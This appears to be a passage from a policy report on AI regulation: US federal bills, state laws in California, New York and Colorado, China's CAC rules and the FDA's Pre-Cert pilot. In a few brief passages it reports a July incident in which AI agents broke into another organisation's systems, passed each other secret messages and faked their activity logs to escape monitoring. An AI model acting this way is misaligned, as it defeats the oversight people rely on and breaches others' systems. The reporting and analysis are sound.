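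Rivalry between companies is a less convincing motive. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon develops its own models, but it also owns a stake in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so it could both gain and lose from the shutdown.

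The 2024 election brought in a government hostile to Biden's rules, but by mid-2026 the approaching congressional elections were pushing the other way. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observed that a hands-off policy put the administration at odds with most of the country. CSIS took the June order as a sign that those who want faster AI development were still in charge. The shutdown ten days later made that judgement look premature.

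Some companies responded to the confusion by asking for more regulation, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that parts of the industry wanted Biden-style rules. A fixed 60-day review would have delayed releases longer than GPT-5.6 was delayed, but companies could have planned for it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that such volatility undermines efforts to govern AI internationally.

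### Bills for a new regulator

Congress could give the American testers the legal powers they lack, but its first attempts were modest. A draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million for CAISI, slightly more than the British institute has. A separate bill, which a House committee took up in June, would write the centre's duties into law, making the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish. Because of a spending ceiling, that bill could raise the centre's funding only to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that little might happen until "some scary thing happens", after which interest could rise suddenly.

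The Hugging Face incident in July was a good candidate. In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies sent the Senate a letter asking for government-set safety standards and compulsory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

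In June Anthropic asked for a statute that would let the government block unsafe models. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic had just lost its best model for nearly three weeks, so it had an obvious interest in how easily officials could block models, though it may also have sincerely feared that they would misuse that power.

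Lawmakers have since moved further from Anthropic's draft. By 4 December they had three serious proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law.
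- The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for certain harms their models cause. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Any of these bills would end the dependence on developers' consent that has limited both institutes since 2023. But all three would keep the new regulator in the Department of Commerce, leaving open whether it belongs in a department that exists to promote business. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State because of Commerce's role.

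None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not begin for 18 months. The White House is moving faster. A body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

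## State AI laws in California, New York and Colorado

The main federal bills would leave stronger state laws in force, so existing state laws still matter. California passed the first American law aimed at frontier AI developers in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a tougher bill. New York then rewrote its own law to resemble California's, and Colorado replaced a law on AI discrimination before any company had to comply. In all three states, companies ended up with lighter duties than legislators had first approved.

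### The bill California's governor vetoed

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a detailed safety protocol. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage, or mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year.

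OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, arguing that it would drive investment out of the state. Companies that publish their models for anyone to download also objected that a developer's duty of care extended to some copies that other people had modified. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened against it too, a move that *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls unusual. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk of xAI.

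Wiener amended SB 1047 in August 2024 to give critics some of what they wanted. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* describes how the amended bill replaced a proposed state agency with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The bill also reserved the largest fines for violations that had caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic had asked for changes like these. Its chief executive wrote afterwards that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the other large developers still opposed it.

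Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a rule based on model size could give the public a "false sense of security", since a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

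Newsom's point about size is fair, because computing power is a crude guide to danger. His point about settings is weaker, since a model that can help somebody make a nerve agent is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails. Newsom also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, thanked him for protecting its position as the industry's global hub. This shared concern doesn't prove that companies obtained the veto. SB 53, which followed a year later, helps show whether his other objections mattered to him.

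### Trust, but verify

Newsom asked three academics to work out a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), in June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Under this approach, because companies understand their models best, the state would make them disclose what they know and then give other people the means to check it.

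Part of Bommasani and colleagues' case for checking was that tobacco and oil companies had known about the harms of their products and misled the public. They were careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives, but they found the industry secretive. On one index, major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. Some companies threatened in their terms of service to ban outside researchers who exposed safety flaws.

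They therefore called third-party assessment "essential" and warned that transparency is often not enough by itself. They also recommended an incident-reporting system modelled on those for aircraft and medicines, which collect reports of near misses as well as injuries.

The report also describes evidence that emerged after the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. If this was the empirical analysis Newsom had asked for, it supported rules at least as strong as those in SB 1047.

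### The two texts compared

In July 2025 Wiener used the report to expand SB 53, a change his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares SB 1047 with the final text of SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
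| **Safety plan** | Must meet a duty of reasonable care and include a shutdown | The company decides what to promise, then must publish it and keep to it |
| **Dangerous models** | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| **Audits** | Every year, by an outsider | None |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours, if an incident raises the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, in most cases only after somebody is hurt; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
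| **Whistleblowers** | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks | Employees who work on these risks |
| **Liability and fines** | Up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first harmful violation and 30% for later ones, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $200 million in computing power could have been fined $20 million for a first violation that hurt somebody and $60 million for a second, not counting damages. Under SB 53, the state can collect at most $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company subject to the law's main duties takes in that much revenue within a day.

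SB 53 improves on the earlier bill in some ways. Large developers have to plan for the risks of models they use only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and normally have to send the state a summary of those risks every three months. The law bars them from misleading the public about catastrophic risk or whether they are following their own plans. The revenue threshold spares start-ups most of the requirements. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

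SB 53 does reflect lessons from SB 1047, but those lessons can't explain many of the provisions it dropped. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and still doesn't take into account how a model is used. Newsom had criticised both features in SB 1047, yet he signed SB 53. A crude threshold may matter less when the duties attached to it are light, but that would mean the real issue in 2024 was how heavy the duties were.

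Late amendments weakened SB 53. An earlier version required yearly independent audits, according to LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service. A California State Assembly analysis lists other late changes: legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

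None of these changes came from the working group, which had wanted more outside checking. The law's preamble copies much of the language in the group's report, including a sentence listing the key instruments of transparency. The report's version lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information, but the law's version leaves out third-party evaluations.

Legislators could have postponed compulsory audits until there were enough auditors, although the shortage of qualified people and the lack of agreed standards are a reasonable argument against requiring them. Wiener expects the idea to return, and said early in 2026 that this might happen under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. Newsom seems to have thought the law insufficient, saying it "does a little,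 not enough", as quoted in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group.

The whistleblower rules are narrower than they were in 2024, though *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) overstates the problem a little. For example, SB 53 doesn't cover a sales engineer at a large developer who learns that the company has skipped a test it had promised to run. But skipping the test breaks the law, and California's general whistleblower statute already protects employees who report lawbreaking. If the company has kept all its promises and the model is dangerous anyway, the engineer isn't protected for reporting the danger, because that protection covers only employees whose job is to manage such risks.

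### The first year of SB 53

The first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required safeguards for such a model, meant to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

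OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had sponsored SB 53, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

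Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about OpenAI's intentions, but the dispute exposes a flaw in SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to write their protocols in enough detail for a third party to tell easily whether they had followed them, but SB 53 does not. A developer that makes vague promises can therefore choose a convenient interpretation later, and is harder to fine than one that makes precise promises. OpenAI could also have changed its framework before the launch, since SB 53 allows changes if the company publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI should at least have done that seems fair.

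ARI had predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because SB 53 gives the state no routine way to check compliance. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the evidence came from a small group reading public documents, roughly as ARI had predicted. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires should help with enforcement.

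The Hugging Face incident in July was a bigger test, and the state said it fell below the law's reporting threshold. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. But a company must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Mission Local cites METR's finding that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That seems at least close to the definition, though officials could reasonably conclude that it didn't make a catastrophe much more likely.

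Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill treated a model acting on its own, without being asked, as a reportable incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. But the bill's ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk had an exception for training and reasonable evaluation, so it might not have stopped OpenAI's tests.

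Because the new law was of little use, state attorneys general turned to older ones. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) warned OpenAI that it may have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI supported the law only after Newsom signed it. Its proposal would cover a model that broke through another organisation's security and exposed confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face attack but is a poor fit for many other dangers. Still, the new duty would apply to OpenAI as well as its rivals. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session and did not say whether it would do the monitoring if the amendment failed.

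In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order was a quick response to a scandal, like the EU's ban on intimate deepfakes. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a guide by a large group of researchers to putting the law into practice, still listed better reporting of serious incidents among California's needs.

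The guide's list of contributors also shows that the state and the companies it regulates are hiring from the same small field. By the time the guide came out, one contributor had moved to the state office that receives incident reports, Cuéllar had gone to Anthropic, and an adviser had joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit what any of them wrote.

Starting in January 2027, that state office must publish a yearly summary of incidents. If it still interprets the threshold the same way, the first summary could be very short.

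### New York rewrites a law after passing it

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. The New York bill resembled SB 1047 more closely than SB 53 did. It banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

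A New York governor can sign a bill in exchange for legislators' promise to amend it later, so the text that takes effect may differ from the one both houses passed. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of RAISE with the wording of SB 53. The sponsors resisted, and she signed the bill in December 2025 after they agreed on a compromise, which the legislature put into law early the next year.

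New York's law kept its name, but California's text displaced most of the original. The ban on risky releases was removed, the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, and the law now applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York did keep a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

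SB 53 didn't take effect until January 2026, so Hochul couldn't have based these changes on evidence that it worked better. One respectable reason for them was consistency with California. While the bill was on her desk, MultiState (2025), a company that tracks state legislation, suggested that matching laws in two large states might be easier to defend against a federal attempt to override them. That explains why New York would want the same kind of law as California, but not why it had to cut the bill's fines by 90%.

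### Colorado replaces a law before it starts

Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat, to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. They also had to assess the system's effects and tell people when it had contributed to a decision against them. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, called the act a de facto national standard in the absence of action by Congress.

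Governor Jared Polis reluctantly signed Colorado's AI Act and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They tried in the spring of 2025 and failed. In August, talks between technology companies, consumer groups and other interests broke down over who should be liable for a biased system, and legislators postponed the start date to 30 June 2026 instead.

Pressure then came from outside the state as well. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. In May the legislature replaced the act with a narrower one that dropped the duty of care and the compulsory assessments. Companies will mainly have to tell people when an automated system plays a large part in an important decision, explain a refusal, and offer a human review. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

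Colorado's original act never applied to anyone, so there were no records of how well it worked or what it cost. Its critics had some evidence in lawyers' estimates and in complaints from the schools, hospitals and small firms that would have had to comply. People who lose a job or a loan to a biased system had no comparable evidence, because the law that would have produced it was repeatedly delayed. They now have a right to an explanation, which they didn't have in 2024, but they will have to notice the problem themselves.

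### One text for the whole country

Companies often complain about the patchwork of state laws, and they are partly right. If one state defines a frontier developer by computing power and another by revenue, lawyers have to analyse each law separately. But differences in strictness add less work than they appear to. A company that must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California can write one report and send it to both states within 72 hours.

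It matters more whose text becomes the common one. If other states will copy the first law, companies have reason to lobby hard over it and then support its spread, because a mild standard in ten states makes a tough one in the eleventh look odd. SB 53 also suits companies that already had safety frameworks. Wiener's office says that it "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field, so the main new burden falls on rivals that had promised less.

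OpenAI calls its version of this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard. Calvin said it "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". Newsom similarly described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois has passed its own version, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same basic design in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. The Next Web describes the New York and Illinois laws as stronger than California's, and OpenAI backed both, so a shared standard doesn't have to stay as weak as the weakest state law.

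Some investors and executives wanted to block state AI laws altogether. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to spend on elections. It favours one national standard over separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees, including one for California's state elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more regulation.

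The committees launched after New York had passed RAISE, so they can't have influenced its original terms. They may have affected the rewrite, but Hochul also had her own reasons to avoid a fight with a large industry. Their greatest effect may be on legislators who see what happened to Bores and decide to work on something else, but there would be no evidence of the bills those legislators chose not to introduce.

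Supporters of a national override of state AI laws have not got one. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn with a defence bill and failed. Donald Trump then turned to an executive order. A draft, described in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, called California's SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law" and proposed to cut funding to states with laws like it. The order he signed in December 2025 set up a Justice Department team to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband grants.

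An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 was still in force in November 2026. The threat may have worked better in Colorado, where the Justice Department intervened weeks before the legislature gave way, though legislators had already been trying to rewrite the act for two years.

Under SB 53, California can let developers follow a future federal rule on incident reports instead of its own, but only if the federal rule is at least as strict. The state must withdraw that permission if the federal rule is no longer as strict. SB 53 also overrides any rule on catastrophic AI risk that a Californian city or county has adopted since the start of 2025.

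## China's step-by-step AI rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has written separate rules for each use of AI that worried the authorities, rather than a single law like the EU's AI Act. It started with the algorithms that choose what people see online. The CAC exists mainly to control online content, but the Communist Party also wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030, so both the government and companies can press the CAC to regulate lightly.

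### One application at a time

Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) traces the first rules to a 2017 backlash against ByteDance's news apps. The apps used algorithms to choose what each reader saw, and the Communist Party feared losing its power to set the agenda. The rules, in effect since March 2022, require platforms to adjust their lists of hot topics by hand to suit official priorities and give users the right to turn recommendations off.

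Some provisions began outside the government. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes a 2020 magazine article about food delivery workers endangered by routing algorithms. The article caused a public outcry, and the rules ended up protecting pay and rest for workers scheduled by algorithms. Delivery companies had little reason to want these protections, so outsiders other than businesses can also change Chinese rules.

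The same rules created the algorithm registry. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion must tell the CAC how it trained and uses the algorithm, and must assess its security. The CAC publishes a shortened version of each filing. Every later set of rules has reused the registry.

| Rules | In force | Main additions | What they reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation algorithms** | March 2022 | Manual control of hot topics, users' rights, the registry | Older rules on online content |
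| **Synthetic media ("deep synthesis")** | January 2023 | Labels on generated content, checks on prompts and outputs | The registry |
| **Generative AI** | August 2023 | Duties over training data and chatbot output | The registry, the labels |
| **Content labelling** | September 2025 | Hidden labels in files, checks by platforms | The 2023 list of what needs a visible label, registry filings |

This is mostly layering, with some conversion, since the CAC built the registry for news feeds and shopping apps and now uses it for chatbots. The approach also let officials learn about the technology as they went, including from the companies they regulate. When they first met companies to discuss filings, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and company staff had to explain with metaphors. Sheehan sees such meetings as awkward but probably necessary.

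Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, provides the best-documented case of a company shaping these rules. It popularised the term "deep synthesis" to replace "deepfakes", which had become politically toxic, and the CAC adopted it. But the new term covered much more than deepfakes, including generated text and virtual worlds, which made the rule broader.

The labelling rules of 2025 mainly fill in details. A generated video needs a label that viewers can see and another in the file's metadata that software can read. A platform that finds the metadata label must warn viewers. If it detects only other signs of AI, it must mark the video as suspected AI content. A provider can leave off the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility, but it must keep a record for at least six months. This exemption is convenient for film studios and advertisers, but a fraudster could also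 get it by agreeing to the terms.

### The generative AI measures, April to July 2023

The CAC and its partner ministries signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On paper the rules already covered most generative AI, but the CAC decided they were not enough. The labels required by the rules help with fake videos but do little about a chatbot that gives wrong or politically unwelcome answers.

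The CAC published a new draft on 11 April 2023 and the final text, called the Interim Measures, in July. The table compares Huang, Toner and colleagues' (2023) translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

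| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | Provider must be able to ensure it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| **Output** | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| **Scope** | Developing and using generative AI products, and serving the mainland public | Serving the mainland public |
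| **Research and internal use** | No exemption | Exempt unless the public gets the service |
| **Security assessment and registry** | Every public service, before launch | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| **Forbidden output** | Filter it, and retrain the model or otherwise prevent a repeat within three months | Promptly stop and remove it, correct the model, and report to the authorities |
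| **Penalties where other laws set none** | Warnings, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, then suspension |

Suppose a company trains a model on a billion web pages, of which a million, or 0.1%, are inaccurate. It would have broken the draft rule because it couldn't "ensure" accuracy. Under the final text, it could comply by showing that it had filtered out unreliable sites and checked samples. Sheehan had called the draft's standard "a potentially insurmountable hurdle" for chatbots, which is a good technical reason to change it.

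The research exemption may be a smaller concession than it looks. The English translation of the draft covers developing generative AI and, separately, serving the public, but the Chinese can also be read as covering development only when it leads to a public service. On that reading, the final text mostly clarified the draft's scope. Either way, a university can now experiment, or a bank can build a model for its own staff, without following these measures.

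The removal of the fine matters even less, because it was only about $1,500 to $15,000 at 2023 exchange rates, a negligible amount for a company like Baidu. The authorities can still suspend a service, and China's privacy law allows fines of up to 5% of a company's turnover.

Users lost some privacy protection. The draft barred providers from profiling people based on what they typed. The final text dropped that ban but added one on collecting unnecessary personal information. It is stricter elsewhere. AGORA's version of the final text includes a duty to report forbidden output to the authorities, which is missing from Huang and colleagues' version of the draft.

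The CAC relaxed its demand for factual accuracy, which no chatbot could guarantee, but hardly loosened the political controls, which it cared about most. Both the draft and the final measures require content to reflect socialist values, and the final version also forbids "harming the nation's image". Zou and Zhang, academics in Sydney and Beijing, find that the measures focus particularly on the safety and security of content.

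Companies also have to do more than the July text alone suggests. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that sets numerical thresholds for the text's vague duties. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers have to be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from a list of those it should not answer. It must also refuse no more than 5% of the questions sampled from a list of those it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject.

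### Who softened the text

The CAC accepted comments on the draft until 10 May 2023 but did not publish them or say which ones it had followed. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, therefore had to use public statements by industry participants and legal experts as clues to what those groups had submitted. Sheehan described a lively debate among scholars, companies and policymakers about how to keep control of content without stifling a young industry.

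The signatures are better evidence. The CAC issued the draft alone, but seven government bodies issued the final text. The increase alone is weak evidence, because the CAC usually drafts alone and brings in other ministries at the end. But four of the seven had signed neither of the earlier sets of rules. They were the education ministry, the broadcasting regulator, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency.

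The wording changed in the same direction. The final text cites China's law on scientific and technological progress as part of its legal basis and places "equal emphasis on development and security". It also adds plans for public training data and shared computing. These passages look like the work of ministries that promote industry, but nobody outside the government can say who wrote them.

On 28 April 2023, between the two versions, the party's Politburo also called for attention to the development of artificial general intelligence and for an environment that encourages innovation, while guarding against risks. Regulators would not have needed to hear from companies to understand this signal.

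This makes commercial pressure unusually hard to isolate in China. Regulatory capture, as defined earlier, requires action by the industry itself. If the state loosens a rule because it wants strong AI companies, the companies benefit just as much, but this isn't capture. Technical learning is probably enough to explain the change to the accuracy rules. It explains the research exemption less well, since a government can regulate research if it wants to. The wish to catch up with American developers seems the more likely motive for that exemption. Lobbying may have contributed to both changes.

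Records show how short an access period some industry officials wanted in the American executive order of June 2026, but no comparable record exists for the Chinese measures. Sheehan works backwards from the finished rules, tracing their terms through articles, speeches and think-tank reports. This method works well for proposals that scholars publish but often misses those that executives make in private. The known history therefore probably overstates scholars' influence on the rules and understates that of companies.

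### The law that keeps being postponed

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced it would begin preparing a draft AI law for the national legislature. Sheehan expected the law to be a broad "capstone" that would build on the narrower rules. The State Council listed the law again in its 2024 plan. Its 2025 plan did not list an AI law, only legislative work on the healthy development of AI.

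The government has not said much about why. It may have wanted to spare Chinese companies a heavy new law while they competed with American companies, and in early 2025 the success of DeepSeek's models gave it a reason to leave the industry alone. Other explanations are less commercial. The narrow rules already gave the CAC most of what it needed to control content. A general law would also have to settle which ministry is in charge, and Sheehan notes that Chinese ministries are famously competitive.

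Meanwhile, the legislature took a smaller step, in keeping with the incremental policymaking Lindblom described. In October 2025, it amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI that promises support for research and better monitoring of risks. The amendment took effect in January 2026.

In 2026 officials again began to talk about speeding up AI legislation, though none of their reported promises included a date. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research into legislation on AI and other subjects. That summer an NDRC spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the AI law itself, in a briefing that also included praise for growth of more than 30% in AI-related industries (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, another NDRC official, said that China would speed up a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law (Caixin, 2026,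 *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*).

Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI, and further laws on important uses. Some of the planned legislation would help companies, because it is meant to secure the supply of data, computing power and algorithms. At the same news conference, NDRC officials promoted the "AI Plus" programme, which is intended to drive growth by spreading AI through the economy, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

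It is therefore too early to read the announcement as a turn towards stricter regulation. Even a planning agency that cared only about growth would have good reason to want a clear national law, since companies invest more easily when they know the rules. The draft will depend heavily on which agency leads the writing. The CAC would probably put content first, while the NDRC would be more likely to start from industry's needs.

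### A warning in the party's journal

Thirteen days after Wang's announcement, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on global AI governance under the byline Qing Yuan (2026). The essay went well beyond content control. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on 27 November.

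Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post adds that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

The warning is consistent with earlier official concern about AI, but much of the essay is diplomacy. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security had listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the regime. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that policymakers had already been preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers. But the essay appeared three days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, where AI was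 on the agenda. It attacks export controls and "small circles" of countries that bypass the United Nations, without naming the United States.

The essay doesn't call for a slowdown either. It says AI should stay under human control, with red lines that nobody may cross, but that governments should also leave industry reasonable room to experiment. The 2023 measures balance control and experimentation in much the same way. They exempt research, so they don't apply to a model until the public can use it, and they do little about a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did in July. Wang's safety standards could close that gap if they are binding and if "whole life cycle" includes the months before release.

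## The US Food and Drug Administration and software that keeps changing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI under a system for devices that Congress set up in 1976, whereas China's internet regulator wrote new rules for each new kind of AI. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, 76% of them in radiology, according to Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The agency can keep a product off the market, which few AI governance bodies can do, but it gets about half its money from the industries it regulates.

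### Approval for a fixed product

Companies can bring a medical device to the American market by three main routes. Most use the 510(k) route, which requires showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through De Novo classification, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. In the 2025 financial year the FDA received 4,151 submissions by the 510(k) route and 69 De Novo requests, according to its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

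By any of these routes, the FDA authorises a particular version of the product. If the company later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. That works well enough for a hip implant, which a company may redesign every few years, but the developer of an AI tool could retrain it on new scans every month. Reviewing each update separately would delay improvements, and the developer might hold them for a single release or leave a known weakness unfixed to avoid another application. But retraining can also make a tool worse for some patients while its average score goes up, so the FDA can't allow updates without checking them.

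### Vetting the company instead of the product

The FDA first responded with the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, launched in July 2017. The agency would check whether a company reliably built good software, then review that company's products more lightly. Nine companies volunteered. FDA staff interviewed their engineers, security teams and managers, and looked at records of complaints, defects and updates that the companies had to reverse. They gathered 250 indicators and metrics.

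To test the idea, the staff prepared mock applications based on these appraisals and compared them with ordinary ones. Every real product still went through the ordinary review, so no patient depended on the experiment.

The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), lists many obstacles. The pilot stopped at nine participants because a paperwork law makes agencies seek approval before asking ten or more people or companies identical questions. The FDA could formally try the approach only on De Novo requests, so it had few devices to test. Any special rules it wrote for one participant's device would also have covered equivalent devices from companies it had never appraised. Participants volunteered a lot of information, but in forms that were hard to compare. The agency also had not set its criteria in advance, and its appraisals were too vague to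 support a decision.

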